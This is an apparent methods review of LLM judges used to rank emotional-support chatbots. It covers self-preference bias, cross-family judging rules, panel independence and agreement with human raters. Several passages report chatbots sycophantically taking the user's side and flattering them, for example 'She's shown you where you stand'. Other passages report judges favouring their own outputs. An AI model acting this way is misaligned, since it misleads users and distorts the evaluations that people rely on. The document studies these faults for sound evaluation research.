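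Judges ranked their own answers an average of 1.22 positions higher than the other seven judges did. This gap ranged from 0.32 positions for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Win rates alone would have been misleading because they don't account for how other judges ranked the same answers. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of competitors, but the other judges also ranked them highly, so the gap was only 0.97 positions. The smaller Qwen model ranked its own answers above just 18.8% of competitors, but this was still higher than the other judges ranked them.

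When Ansari and colleagues compared both judges in a family with judges from other families, the lead was 1.27 positions. They say this figure can't separate family preference from preference for one's own text, because it includes the model that wrote each answer. But the two averages together allow a rough separation. If only the model that wrote an answer favoured it, averaging in the family's other judge would halve the lead, to about 0.6. The lead didn't shrink, so the other judge must favour the answer too. Solving for both effects gives a lead over judges from other families of about 1.4 positions for the model that wrote the answer and 1.2 for the other judge. This supports excluding the whole family from judging its own models' answers.

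The matrix of older models is less helpful on this question. Awuni and colleagues state that no model judged its own text, but the larger and smaller models of each family judged the same replies in different runs. Unless a third model wrote those replies, models must have judged their own replies in one of the runs.

Familiar wording probably explains part of the same-family effect. An LLM assigns a probability to each word or part of a word, so researchers can measure how predictable a reply is to a judge. In Awuni and colleagues' study, the average probability was about 0.50 for replies from the judge's own family and 0.25 for others. Accounting for this difference reduced the same-family effect by 61%. Familiarity did not necessarily cause 61% of the effect, because judges may find a reply both predictable and good for the same reason. A better test would be to reword replies so that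 they are less predictable but no worse.

Self-preference disappeared in the story experiment, as we would expect if wording matters most. Chae and colleagues see this as evidence against familiarity as an explanation, since a model's own choices should be familiar to it. But their design removed familiar wording, so it could only test familiarity with ideas.

Hiding the chatbots' names is sensible but not enough to stop judges from favouring their own answers. Chae and colleagues found that labelling a set "your own selection" instead of the work of another language model raised its rating by 0.43 points out of seven, regardless of who had chosen it. But in Ansari and colleagues' study, judges favoured their own answers even when the names were hidden, and showing the names slightly reduced those answers' average lead, from 1.24 to 1.15 positions. Doctors have not finished reviewing the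 answers, so some judges may have been right to rank their own higher.

### What the rule costs

When the two replies in a pair come from different model families, the rule excludes judges from both families. *HEART*'s methods section names only GPT and Claude as judges, which leaves no judge to compare a GPT reply with a Claude one. The results section also includes Gemini judges.

The ranking includes four GPT, four Claude and three Gemini models. Counting the eligible judges for each of its 153 pairs shows how much the rule removes:

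| Families that supply judges | Pairs with no eligible family | With one | With two | With three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT and Claude | 16 | 92 | 45 | – |
| GPT, Claude and Gemini | 0 | 40 | 92 | 21 |

With only GPT and Claude judges, 16 pairs have no LLM verdict, including GPT-5 against every Claude model. Adding Gemini gives every pair at least one judge, but pairs with only one judge can't be decided by a vote.

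Researchers need five model families to keep three judges from different families on every pair, because the rule can exclude two families per pair. A panel of k judges needs k + 2 families. Comparing all 153 pairs on all 300 dialogue histories, with three judges who each see the replies in both orders, would take 275,400 requests.

It isn't clear whether *HEART* always followed its rule. It reports that the GPT, Claude and Gemini judges agreed in 78.8% of comparisons, so all three must have judged the same pairs. The rule allows this only for the 21 pairs without a reply from any of their families. The researchers don't report whether they limited the analysis to those pairs or suspended the rule.

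The rule also means that different judges assess different chatbots. A Bradley-Terry model can rank GPT-5 against a Claude model through common opponents such as Kimi K2, but Claude judges would decide the match between GPT-5 and Kimi, while GPT judges would decide the one between Claude and Kimi. If GPT judges give warmth more weight than Claude judges do, the two chatbots face different standards, and their ranking depends on that difference as well as on the quality of their replies.

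Researchers can avoid both problems by using judges from families that aren't in the test. In Reese and colleagues' study of replies to users with symptoms of psychosis, Gemini, Qwen and Kimi judged replies by GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Llama models. With this approach, three families are enough for three judges, and the same panel judges every reply. But a ranking that includes every leading chatbot leaves only weaker models as judges. Choosing judges from different families doesn't guarantee independence either. Pombal and colleagues cite evidence that judges also favour models trained on text the judges generated.

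Another option is to use equal numbers of judges from each model's family, for example one GPT and one Claude judge on a GPT-Claude pair. Their favouritism cancels out only if it is equally strong. In Ansari and colleagues' study, the lead GPT-5.6 Sol gave its own answers was more than four times the lead Claude Sonnet 5 gave its own.

When judges from several model families are available, it is best for every judge to compare every pair and for researchers to calculate the ranking twice, with and without verdicts on pairs that include the judge's own family. Having every judge's verdict on every pair lets researchers measure favouritism instead of assuming it. If two chatbots swap places between the rankings, researchers shouldn't claim that either is better.

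### Does a panel add independent evidence?

Panels are useful if their members make different mistakes. If three judges are each right 80% of the time, their majority vote is right about 90% of the time when their mistakes are unrelated, but only 80% of the time when they all make the same mistakes.

In Reese and colleagues' study, the majority vote of three judges had a kappa of 0.74 with the agreed human answers. The best single judge, Gemini, had 0.75, while Qwen had 0.68 and Kimi 0.56. If yes and no were equally common and the judges' mistakes were unrelated, the majority vote should have reached about 0.85.

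The judges' agreement with each other helps explain the shortfall. If their mistakes were unrelated, the kappa between two judges would be roughly the product of their kappas with the human answers.

| Pair of judges | Kappa expected from unrelated mistakes | Actual kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini and Qwen | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| Gemini and Kimi | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| Qwen and Kimi | 0.38 | 0.58 |

The three judges' votes weren't independent. All three pairs of judges agreed more than expected, so the judges often differed from the human answers in the same cases. The judges may have been right in some of those cases, since the two human raters had no clinical training.

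The same calculation suggests that the judges' mistakes overlap more in *HEART*. Its LLM judges matched people's choices in 78.7% of comparisons on average. If their mistakes were unrelated, two judges would agree with each other about 66% of the time, but they agreed 85.9% of the time.

Low agreement between judges doesn't guarantee independence either. The eight judges in Ai and colleagues' advertising study had an average kappa of only about 0.4 with each other, yet seven of them preferred unlabelled advertisements at the very end of the answer. People liked them best late in the answer, but not at the end. On a scale where the scores for four positions add up to 1, people gave the end position 0.28 and Claude Opus 4.6 gave it 0.69. A majority vote can't correct a preference that most of the panel shares. After training on other human choices, Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, predicted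 human choices significantly better than the eight-judge vote.

In emotional support, the equivalent could be a shared preference for warm, generic replies. *HEART* reports that LLM judges tended to favour such replies when they disagreed with people. Cross-family judging wouldn't fix this, because GPT, Claude and Gemini judges could all prefer "I'm so sorry you're going through this" to the reply that mentions last night's visit.

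Researchers can estimate how many independent judges a panel is worth. If the correlation between any two judges' mistakes is r, a panel of k judges is worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

independent ones. Three judges with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.5. Awuni and colleagues cite a study called *Nine judges, two effective votes*, and by this formula nine judges are worth two when the correlation is 0.44.

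A panel can still be worth having, because Reese and colleagues couldn't have known that Gemini would do best until they compared the judges with the human answers. If they had picked Kimi alone, their kappa would have been 0.56 instead of the panel's 0.74. In Pombal and colleagues' tests, a majority vote of judges from five families also reduced self-preference, though it didn't eliminate it. Including accurate judges helped more than including many families, so adding a weak model just to have another family on the panel may make the verdicts worse.

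## Agreement between LLM judges and the human majority

A panel of LLM judges can stand in for human raters only if it picks the replies people would pick. *HEART* reports that its LLM judges agreed with people in 78.7% of comparisons and that people agreed with each other in 79.5%. Figures like these, which researchers often cite as a reason to replace raters with LLM judges, are weaker evidence than they look because "agreement" can mean several things and it matters which pairs the judges get wrong.

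### Three ways to count a match

Human-LLM majority agreement is the share of pairs on which the majority of LLM judges picks the same reply as the majority of human raters. Suppose that, for the woman whose father is in a care home, four of five raters and two of three LLM judges prefer the specific reply. The majorities agree, so this pair counts as a full match. A randomly picked judge matches the human majority two times out of three, and matches a randomly picked rater in (2/3 × 4/5) + (1/3 × 1/5), or 60%, of cases.

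The same votes therefore give 100%, 67% or 60% agreement, depending on the measure. The majority measure suits researchers who plan to use the panel's verdict in place of a human vote. Average agreement with single raters suits those who want to know whether a judge behaves like another human rater.

*HEART* defines the majority measure in its methods section, but its results section reports an "average human-model agreement rate" over 1,125 comparisons. Agreement was highest for GPT-o3 and lowest for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, so the researchers apparently tested each judge separately and averaged the results. It is unclear whether they compared each judge with the raters' majority or with individual raters.

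### The replacement argument

The argument for replacing raters runs like this:

1. LLM judges agree with people as often as people agree with each other.
2. A judge that does so is as good as one more human rater.
3. Replacing raters with equally good judges leaves the results the same, apart from chance.

*HEART*'s figures don't establish that an LLM judge agrees with people as often as another person would. Even if it did, it could still favour one chatbot in most of the cases where it disagrees with them.

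### Are the two rates comparable?

If 78.7% is the judges' average agreement with single raters, it is comparable to the 79.5% agreement between raters. If it is their agreement with the majority of five raters, the right comparison is how often a sixth rater would match that majority. A sixth rater would usually match the majority more often than a single rater, because individual tastes affect a majority less.

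If a share p of all possible raters prefers the more popular reply in a pair, two raters agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². If the majority of five raters picks the popular reply with probability M, a sixth rater matches that majority with probability pM + (1 − p)(1 − M).

The sixth rater's average agreement with the majority depends on how difficulty varies between pairs. At one extreme, raters all agree on some pairs and choose at random on the rest. Two raters then agree 79.5% of the time if 59% of pairs are the kind everyone agrees on, since 0.59 + 0.41/2 = 0.795. The sixth rater also matches the majority on 79.5% of pairs, because they match it half the time when everyone chooses at random. At the other extreme, all pairs are equally hard. Agreement of 79.5% then requires p = 0.884, which gives M = 0.987, and the sixth rater matches the majority on 87% of pairs.

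| Comparison | Pairs are clear or coin-flips | Pairs are equally hard |
|---|---|---|
| One rater with another | 79.5% | 79.5% |
| One rater with the majority of five others | 79.5% | 87% |
| The majority of five raters with the majority of five others | 79.5% | 97% |

Real pairs fall somewhere between these extremes. If 78.7% is how often a single judge agrees with the majority, the judge does between one and nine percentage points worse than another person would. If it is how often a whole panel agrees with the majority, the panel could be up to 19 points worse than a second group of five people.

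*HEART* reports that human-model agreement fell to 61.3% on ambiguous pairs, where the five raters had no clear consensus and the LLM judges' ratings on the five axes were mixed. This figure may indicate whether the researchers measured agreement with single votes or with the majority. If the raters split 3 to 2 on these pairs, a judge could agree with at most 60% of the single votes, because the majority's choice matches only three raters in five. Either the 61.3% is agreement with the majority, or the group includes pairs with clearer votes. If it is agreement with the majority, the 78.7% probably is too, and the comparison with 79.5% is then unfair to the human raters.

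Another problem is that the LLM judges apparently couldn't call a tie, while *HEART*'s kappa suggests that its raters could. The GPT, Claude and Gemini judges agreed pairwise in 85.0%, 85.9% and 86.9% of comparisons. With only two possible answers, either all three judges agree or exactly one pair does, so all three should have agreed in (0.850 + 0.859 + 0.869 − 1) / 2, or 78.9%, of comparisons. The paper reports 78.8%. If the judges had often called ties, all three would sometimes have differed, and the figures wouldn't fit so well.

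An LLM judge that never calls a tie can't agree with a rater who does. The researchers may have counted these cases as disagreements, which would lower the judges' agreement rate, or excluded them. If they excluded them, the judges' rate should be compared with how often two raters agreed when both chose a reply. That may have been about 86% of the time, assuming kappa was the same for ties as for either reply.

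### Leaving the rater out of the majority

Researchers sometimes measure how often each rater matches the majority of a group that includes her. This overstates how much she agrees with the other raters, because her own vote helps decide the majority. If five people vote by tossing coins, each matches the group's majority 69% of the time but would match the majority vote of five other people only 50% of the time.

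In the invented test with ten pairs of replies, 84% of the votes matched the majority. To correct this figure, researchers can compare each vote with the majority of the other four and count a 2–2 split as half a match. All votes still match on the four unanimous pairs, and 80% match on the four pairs that split 4 to 1. On the two pairs that split 3 to 2, each of the three majority voters faces a 2–2 split and gets half a match, while the other two voters get none, so the match rate is 30%. The average is (4 × 1 + 4 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.3) / 10, or 78%.

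An LLM judge's vote is never counted in the human majority. If the judge matched that majority on 80% of pairs, it would look worse than people by the first count but might look better by the second. For a fair comparison, researchers should test the judge against the same four-person majorities they use to test the left-out human rater.

### A study with a clearly defined majority

Song, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe their measure more clearly in *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*. They used a simulated patient to train a model to talk with people who have dementia, then compared its replies with those of other models. Three people from a group of six caregivers and four experts judged each of 400 pairs, choosing either reply or a tie. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.52.

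The LLM judge scored each reply for quality of care on a scale from 0 to 1, rather than comparing the replies directly. The researchers counted a difference of more than 0.05 as a win. The resulting verdicts matched the human majority on 81.3% of pairs.

The published figures allow a rough estimate of how often a fourth annotator would have matched the majority of three. Kappa between the judge and the majority was 0.64, which implies chance agreement of about 0.48. If chance agreement between single annotators was similar, two annotators agreed on about 75% of pairs, and a fourth would have matched the majority on roughly 75% to 82%. The judge's agreement rate is near the top of that range, so on this measure the judge did about as well as a person.

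Of the judge's 75 mismatches with people, 51 were pairs that people called a tie but the judge's scores favoured one reply. On the other 24, people and the judge picked opposite winners. The threshold for a tie explains many of those 51. Song and colleagues set it at the median score difference among the pairs that people had tied, so about half of those pairs had to count as wins or losses. The 51 mismatches therefore imply about 102 human ties, which leaves about 298 pairs where people chose a winner. The judge picked the same winner on 92% of these. ESC-Judge's match rate leaves out ties, so it is more comparable to this 92% than to the overall 81.3%.

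Setting the threshold on the same votes used for the test could overstate the judge's agreement with people, but other thresholds from 0.03 to 0.08 changed kappa by less than 0.03. The two kinds of mismatch add up to exactly 75, which leaves no pair on which people chose a winner but the judge's scores were too close to call. This is strange, because we would expect at least a few such pairs in 400 real comparisons.

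Song and colleagues conclude that the judge can compare systems overall but isn't interchangeable with people on individual pairs. They don't use the result to argue for replacing human judges.

### How equal match rates can hide a bias

Two LLM judges can match people's choices equally often and still give a chatbot different win rates. Suppose people prefer chatbot X to chatbot Y in exactly half of all pairs, and a judge matches their choices in 78.7% of pairs. The judge gives X a win rate of 50% if its mismatches favour X and Y equally often, 71.3% if they all favour X, and 28.7% if they all favour Y. On *HEART*'s rating scale, a win rate of 71.3% corresponds to a lead of 158 points, even though people prefer each chatbot equally often.

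Recruiting more people evens out individual tastes, but running a single LLM judge on more pairs doesn't change its tastes.

*HEART*'s judges agreed with each other 85.9% of the time on average, more often than people agreed with each other. But the judges agreed with people less often than we would expect if they had the same preferences as people and only applied them more consistently. For balanced choices between two replies, the correlation between two raters is twice their agreement rate minus one, which gives 0.59 between people and 0.72 between judges. If the underlying preferences were the same, the correlation between a judge and a person would be √(0.59 × 0.72), or 0.65, and they would agree in about 83% of comparisons.

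The reported agreement rate is 78.7%, so the judges' preferences probably differ somewhat from people's. The calculation assumes that all three rates come from similar comparisons without ties. The judges' preference for warm but generic replies also suggests a difference.

The overall results were nevertheless similar. LLM judges rated the models' replies above human ones on the rubric's dimensions in 53.3% of comparisons, while human voters favored the models in 55.5% if ties are split equally. A bias towards generic warmth may have little effect on an average over many models but still change which of two chatbots ranks higher if one writes more generically than the other.

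In *EmplifAI* (She, Pereira and colleagues, 2026), relying on an LLM judge would have changed the result. The researchers collected Japanese dialogues between patients with chronic illnesses and their supporters, then had several models write new ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 100 dialogues from each model from 1 to 5, and three crowdworkers also scored each dialogue. These ratings are pointwise, but they show which model the LLM judge and the crowdworkers would each have placed first.

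| Model that wrote the dialogues | Empathy, judge | Empathy, people | Sense of security, judge | Sense of security, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-o3-pro | 5.00 | 4.03 | 5.00 | 3.87 |
| DeepSeek (32B) | 4.25 | 4.04 | 4.27 | 3.99 |
| LLM-jp (13B, fine-tuned) | 2.47 | 3.27 | 2.60 | 2.99 |

The LLM judge and the crowdworkers placed the two stronger models well above the small one. But the judge put GPT-o3-pro clearly ahead of DeepSeek, while the crowdworkers rated the two equally empathetic and found DeepSeek's supporters slightly more reassuring.

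The judge's empathy scores correlated with people's at 0.72 for DeepSeek's dialogues. None of the correlations that the researchers could calculate for GPT-o3-pro's dialogues was significant. The judge gave almost all of those dialogues full marks, so its scores did not distinguish the better ones from the worse ones and left hardly any variation to compare with people's scores.

The researchers read the dialogues with the largest disagreements and asked Gemini to explain its scores. Its explanations were about formality, accuracy and suitable advice. The crowdworkers seemed to care more about whether the supporter validated the patient's feelings and avoided pushing for action. In one case, GPT-o3-pro pointed out the patient's mistake and added that it wasn't too late to correct it. The contrast is plausible but tentative, because a model's explanation may not describe what produced its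 score, and the researchers inferred the crowdworkers' priorities themselves.

### Large and small gaps in quality

An average match rate also depends on how many of the pairs are easy. Kumar and colleagues examined this in their study of people practising empathic conversation. GPT-4o scored each conversation on six behaviours, for a total between −12 and 12. It also compared pairs of conversations 50,000 times, 10,000 for each of five scenarios, and the researchers turned its choices into Elo ratings. They chose 150 conversations spread evenly from the lowest ratings to the highest.

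In a test with a preregistered analysis, 150 people each read ten pairs of these conversations and chose which one in each pair "would make someone sharing a trouble feel more heard". They received no training or examples. When the LLM scores differed by one point, people chose the higher-scoring conversation 51% of the time, which is no better than chance. They chose it 73% of the time at a gap of five points and 93% at ten points. A curve fitted to all 1,500 choices gives lower rates of 65% and 79% for the two larger gaps, so those rates are uncertain, but people clearly chose the higher-scoring conversation more often as the gap grew.

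These are matches with single people, not majorities, so the 51% could mean that the judge was guessing or that people were divided. Votes from several people on the same pair would help to tell which. The researchers accidentally gave one set of ten pairs to 34 people, but they kept only one person's votes for the main analysis. The full set of votes could show how much people agreed on at least those ten pairs.

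The ranking of the 150 conversations from people's choices correlated at 0.85 with the LLM's Elo ranking. This is good evidence that GPT-4o can tell poor supporters from good ones. The researchers chose the sample to cover the whole range of quality, so the correlation would probably be lower among conversations of similar quality.

Current chatbots score very close together. When Kumar and colleagues had models play the supporter, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 11.58 points, Claude Sonnet 4.5 11.49 and GPT-5.1 11.27. People's choices were close to chance at a gap of one point, so gaps of about 0.3 points or less barely predict which model people would prefer.

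*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* includes a benchmark of paired replies. Some pairs contain an empathetic reply and a short neutral one, while others contain two replies of similar length and content that differ only subtly in empathy. Three to five people rated each reply, and the reply with the higher median rating counts as the more empathetic.

GPT-4o picked this reply in 77.9% of pairs and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 79.7%, but both were less reliable when the difference was subtle. They also did worse on everyday questions (74% and 77%) than on questions with a checkable answer (about 85% for both). The overall rates are almost the same as *HEART*'s, but this doesn't mean the judges are equally good, since adding more pairs with a short neutral reply would probably raise the rates.

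People also agree less when replies are close in quality. In Song's study, kappa between annotators was 0.78 when the trained model was compared with the small model it was built from, and 0.43 when it was compared with GPT-5.4. In the closer match-up, some annotators gave more weight to natural conversation, while others gave more to calming the patient and making safe progress with the care task. A fair test of an LLM judge therefore compares it with people separately for each match-up. *HEART* reports that human-model agreement fell from 78% to 76% on its 20 adversarial histories, but without the rate of agreement between people on the same histories, the drop could reflect harder pairs or worse judging.

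### Testing a judge as a replacement rater

The alternative annotator test is a statistical method for deciding whether an LLM judge can take a rater's place. It needs at least three raters and works like this:

1. Leave out one rater.
2. For each pair of replies, find the share of the other raters who agree with the judge, and the share who agree with the rater left out.
3. Give the pair to whichever of the two has the larger share, or to both if the shares are equal.
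4. Check whether the judge's total falls short of the rater's by less than a margin fixed in advance.
5. Repeat this for every rater, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it succeeds against at least half of them.

The margin allows for the lower cost of an LLM judge. The usual suggestions are 10 percentage points when the LLM is compared with crowdworkers and 20 when it is compared with experts, whose time costs more.

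Suppose the judge and the left-out rater make the same choice on 78 of 100 pairs. On the other 22, most of the remaining raters agree with the left-out rater 12 times and with the judge nine times, and they split evenly once. Both get credit for the 78 shared choices and the even split, so the left-out rater scores 78 + 12 + 1 = 91 and the judge scores 78 + 9 + 1 = 88. The judge is only three points behind, but with so few pairs the true shortfall could be as large as 10.6 points at the usual one-sided 95% confidence level, so the judge just misses the 10-point margin. With 200 pairs and the same proportions, the limit is 8.3 points and the judge succeeds against this rater.

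This test is better than comparing two averages, because the judge and the rater are compared with the same group on the same pairs. But a pass means less when the raters agree less with each other. If their agreement is no better than chance, a judge that picks at random can pass given enough pairs. A judge can also pass while most of its disagreements with the group favour the same chatbot, so researchers should compare win rates as well.

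*HEART* mentions a bootstrap for human-LLM agreement in its methods section, but the results give no interval to show how uncertain the difference between the two agreement rates is. Even if all 1,125 comparisons were independent, the 78.7% would have a 95% margin of about 2.4 points either way. The true margin is probably wider because many comparisons share a dialogue history. The LLM judges could therefore be slightly better than people on this measure or several points worse.

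Researchers can test the difference between the two rates by bootstrapping it, again by dialogue history. If they decided in advance to accept a shortfall of five points, the entire interval should lie above −5. An interval that includes zero isn't enough, since a very small study would almost always produce one. Researchers can calculate an interval for the difference between the judges' and people's win rates in the same way.

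### Correcting LLM results with human votes

Instead of replacing people entirely, researchers can collect human votes on a random sample of pairs and use them to correct the LLM results. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. In its simplest form,

corrected win rate = LLM win rate on all pairs + (human win rate − LLM win rate) on the sample.

Suppose an LLM judge compares chatbots X and Y on 10,000 pairs, and X wins 64%. People vote on 500 of these pairs, one vote each, and choose X in 55%. On those pairs, the judge chooses X in 62%. The judge overstates X's win rate by seven points, so the corrected figure is 64 − 7, or 57%.

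With a judge that matches people about 79% of the time, the correction removes bias but adds little precision. The estimate from the 500 human votes alone has a 95% margin of error of 4.4 points, and the corrected estimate has a margin of 4.1. Giving the LLM verdicts just over half their full weight brings the estimate to 56% and the margin to 3.6 points. That is about as precise as an estimate from 730 human votes, so the 10,000 LLM verdicts add as much precision as roughly 230 more human votes would. A judge that matched people more often would add more precision.

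The correction applies only to the match-up it comes from. A judge that overrates generic warmth may add seven points to the win rate of a chatbot that writes that way and nothing to another's. A ranking of 16 models therefore needs human votes on replies from all of them, with the most votes on models with similar win rates.

Researchers can save money by having people judge mainly the pairs on which LLM judges disagree. If people judge only those pairs, however, researchers will miss every case in which all the LLM judges make the same mistake. One solution is to have people judge every disputed pair and a random tenth of the unanimous ones, then count each sampled unanimous pair ten times when calculating the correction.

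## Whether the preferred reply is the better support

Suppose a man tells two chatbots that a friend missed his birthday dinner. She had texted an hour before to say her mother was in hospital. "She always has an excuse," he writes. "She obviously doesn't care about me." One chatbot answers, "That's so hurtful. You were counting on her, and she's shown you where you stand. You deserve better friends." The other answers, "You were counting on her, and it hurt that she didn't come. But if her mother was in hospital, she may have had no choice. Have you heard from her since?"

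If all five raters and all three LLM judges prefer the first reply because it is warm and takes the man's side, their judgments are perfectly reliable because they all agree. But the judgments are valid only if they measure what the researchers want to know. They may be a valid measure of which reply sounds more supportive, though they are a poor measure of which reply helps the man if the first one leads him to lose a friend.

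Votes can be reliable without being a valid measure of how much a reply helps. If votes have a reliability of r, their correlation with any other measure can't exceed √r, apart from chance. If the average of five votes has a reliability of 0.80, its correlation with how much a reply helps could be as high as 0.89, but it could also be zero or negative.

### The effects of taking the seeker's side

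In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested agreeable replies in three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined a conflict in which an online community had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the community. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that was or wasn't designed to be agreeable.

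People who got the agreeable version felt 1.0 to 2.1 points more in the right on a seven-point scale, and were 0.5 to 1.3 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Both effects were smallest in the live chats. Telling participants that a reply came from a person instead of an AI made no significant difference to either effect.

Participants nevertheless trusted the agreeable chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again. An earlier preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), which covers two of the experiments, reports that participants rated its replies 9% higher in quality.

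The experiments measured intentions straight after the reply, so they don't show whether anyone failed to apologise. In the live chats, nobody established who was at fault, and some participants may have been right not to give way. Even so, the experiments are direct evidence that people can prefer a reply that makes them less likely to mend a relationship. They also show that asking seekers instead of onlookers wouldn't solve the problem, because participants in the live chats were rating replies about their own conflicts.

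### Separating comfort from agreement

A rater who prefers the first reply to the man may be responding to its comfort, its agreement or both. *What Users Cannot See* separates comfort from agreement. The researchers had GPT-5.6 answer 2,991 posts from Reddit forums for venting and advice three times each, once without special instructions, once as a close friend and once as a licensed therapist. Two LLM judges, Qwen3.8-Max and Claude Sonnet 5, then coded nine behaviours in 8,930 of the replies.

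| Group | Behaviour | What the reply does |
|---|---|---|
| Soothe | Emotional validation | Treats the seeker's feelings as understandable |
| Soothe | Regulatory containment | Calms acute distress |
| Soothe | Esteem support | Affirms the seeker's worth or ability |
| Reframe | Cognitive reappraisal | Offers another interpretation of events |
| Reframe | Psychoeducation | Explains the reaction in general terms |
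| Reframe | Moral discordance | Disputes the seeker's view of who is to blame |
| Endorse | Moral concordance | Agrees with the seeker's view of who is to blame |
| Endorse | Appraisal endorsement | States the seeker's guesses about motives or outcomes as fact |
| Endorse | Emotional amplification | Makes the emotion more intense |

The judge first decides whether a behaviour is present and, if it is, rates its severity from 1 to 4. For appraisal endorsement, the sample reply for level 3 is "They clearly don't respect you." "She's shown you where you stand" makes a similar claim about the friend who missed the dinner. Coding presence separately from severity makes it possible to tell whether a rater missed a behaviour or only misjudged its strength.

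Severity 1 in the rubric should mean that a behaviour is present but weak. For appraisal endorsement, however, the rubric describes it as "No endorsement", and it uses similar wording for several other behaviours. A judge who finds no endorsement could therefore reasonably give a score of 0 or 1.

The three groups come from a factor analysis, which finds behaviours that tend to occur together. Endorse and Soothe were almost uncorrelated (0.04), so how much a reply comforts the seeker barely predicts whether it takes their side. The friend and therapist instructions made the difference between the two groups clearer. The table shows how replies changed from GPT-5.6's defaults, in standard deviations.

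| Group | As a friend | As a therapist |
|---|---|---|
| Soothe | +0.35 | +0.48 |
| Reframe | −0.08 | +0.22 |
| Endorse | +0.21 | −0.10 |

The friend and therapist versions were both more soothing than the default, but only the friend version endorsed more. It stated guesses as fact 13 percentage points more often than the therapist version and agreed about blame 7 points more often. Both LLM judges found differences in the same direction.

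### What lay raters missed

The researchers then showed 94 American adults one post each with its three replies, without saying who or what had written the replies. About three people coded each of 90 replies. Two clinically trained raters had also coded 60 of these, and the researchers compared the lay majority's codes with the trained raters' codes wherever the two trained raters agreed.

| Group | Kappa between trained raters | Present cases that lay majorities detected | Absent cases that they recognised |
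|---|---|---|---|
| Soothe | 0.80 | 86% | 59% |
| Reframe | 0.69 | 67% | 80% |
| Endorse | 0.40 | 60% | 86% |

By majority vote, lay raters identified 18 of the 30 cases of endorsement (60%, 95% interval 42% to 75%). The last column gives their specificity: they saw no endorsement in 86% of the cases where both trained raters saw none.

The paper concludes that lay people find endorsement especially hard to recognise, but the table only weakly supports this. A rater who says "present" more often detects more true cases but also raises more false alarms. Adding the two percentages and subtracting 100 roughly allows for this, and gives 45 for Soothe, 47 for Reframe and 46 for Endorse. By this measure, lay majorities recognised all three about equally well but were more reluctant to say that a reply endorsed the seeker's view.

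The trained raters' disagreement is a further problem. Their kappa for Endorse was 0.40, with a 95% interval from 0.04 to 0.64. This kappa describes severity scores, but if it also applies to presence and both raters reported endorsement equally often, each would have marked about 52 of the 180 possible cases (three behaviours in each of 60 replies). The 30 cases they shared would then be only 57% of each rater's list. Across the interval, this overlap ranges from 42% to 72%. At the lower end, chance alone would produce 28 of the 30 shared cases.

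Counting only the cases both trained raters found makes the reference more trustworthy, because it leaves out disputed ones. But we can't tell from the study how many of those 30 cases a third trained rater would have found. The 60% is therefore good evidence that lay raters overlook some endorsement, but it does little to show that they do much worse than professionals.

The study's other main result doesn't depend on the trained raters. Lay people rated the friend's replies an average of 2.87 out of 4 for helpfulness and the therapist's 2.78. The estimated difference was 0.10, with a 90% interval from −0.08 to 0.27. Average helpfulness ratings don't show which version endorses more.

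Raters may still care about endorsement. Even if stating a guess as fact made a reply seem a full point more helpful, a difference of 13 percentage points in how often replies do this would change the average rating by only 0.13, which is well within the interval. A better test would compare two replies to the same post that differ only in whether they take the seeker's side.

### When comfort replaces help

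A reply can also comfort the seeker instead of doing what the seeker asked. Ariel and Laban (2026), in *When Empathy Misses the Goal*, call this goal displacement. To test for it, two raters mentally remove every purely supportive sentence and score what is left. They give 0 or 1 if the rest is a complete reply, 2 if it is noticeably thin, and 3 if almost nothing remains. An average of 2 or more counts as displacement.

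One of their examples is a frightened person who has just lost a job, has two months of savings and asks what to do first. A reply that says only "You're not alone" fails the test, but it passes if it also explains how to claim unemployment benefits. The first reply to the man would also fail if he had asked what to text his friend, because deleting the comfort would leave him with nothing to send.

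The benchmark has 230 invented scenarios. In 130 of them, a practical obstacle rules out the obvious answer, and half of these also involve distress. Another 35 describe people who only want to be heard. The fault in these cases is reverse displacement, in which the chatbot offers solutions they didn't ask for. The remaining 65 have neither an obstacle nor distress and serve as a check.

Ariel and Laban scored 4,134 replies from 18 models themselves, without knowing which model wrote each one. Two outside raters scored a sample and agreed well with them on displacement (weighted kappa 0.82). In the 130 scenarios with an obstacle, displacement ranged from 0% for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to 37.7% for Llama 3 8B, a small older model. Reverse displacement was more persistent, at 5.7% for GPT-5.4 (two of 35 replies) and 22.9% for DeepSeek-V3, which had no ordinary displacement.

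Displacement is a different fault from taking the user's side. In a separate set of 80 replies, 28 flattered the user or took their side and six displaced the goal, but only three did both. Checking for only one of these faults would therefore miss at least half the replies with the other.

These results partly support preference judgments. Across 15 models, those that users ranked higher on Chatbot Arena displaced the goal less often (rank correlation −0.71). In the open model OLMo-2, displacement in scenarios with both an obstacle and distress stayed at 52.3% after training on sample answers, then fell to 13.8% after training on preferences. LLM judges scored the OLMo-2 replies, and such judges matched the outside raters less well on displacement (0.49), but scoring errors alone are unlikely to explain a drop this large.

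General users thus seem to dislike empty comfort. Raters asked to pick the more *empathetic* reply may be more forgiving of it, because the question directs their attention to the comfort.

### Repetition across turns

A reply that wins every comparison can become tiresome if the chatbot keeps using it. In *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue*, Zhan, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) trained a model to label ten tactics in supportive replies, such as validating a feeling, asking a question or giving advice. They found that a tactic used in one reply reappeared in the next with a probability of 0.27 for human supporters and between 0.50 and 0.56 for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. A standard score for similarity of meaning was almost the same for people and models, so it did not reveal this difference.

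Overuse explains part of the repetition. The models gave advice in 64% to 89% of their replies, and a model that gives advice in 80% of its replies will follow advice with more advice 80% of the time, even if its previous reply has no effect on the next. But Zhan and colleagues found that the models were much less likely to use a tactic when their previous reply had not used it, so overuse doesn't explain all of the repetition.

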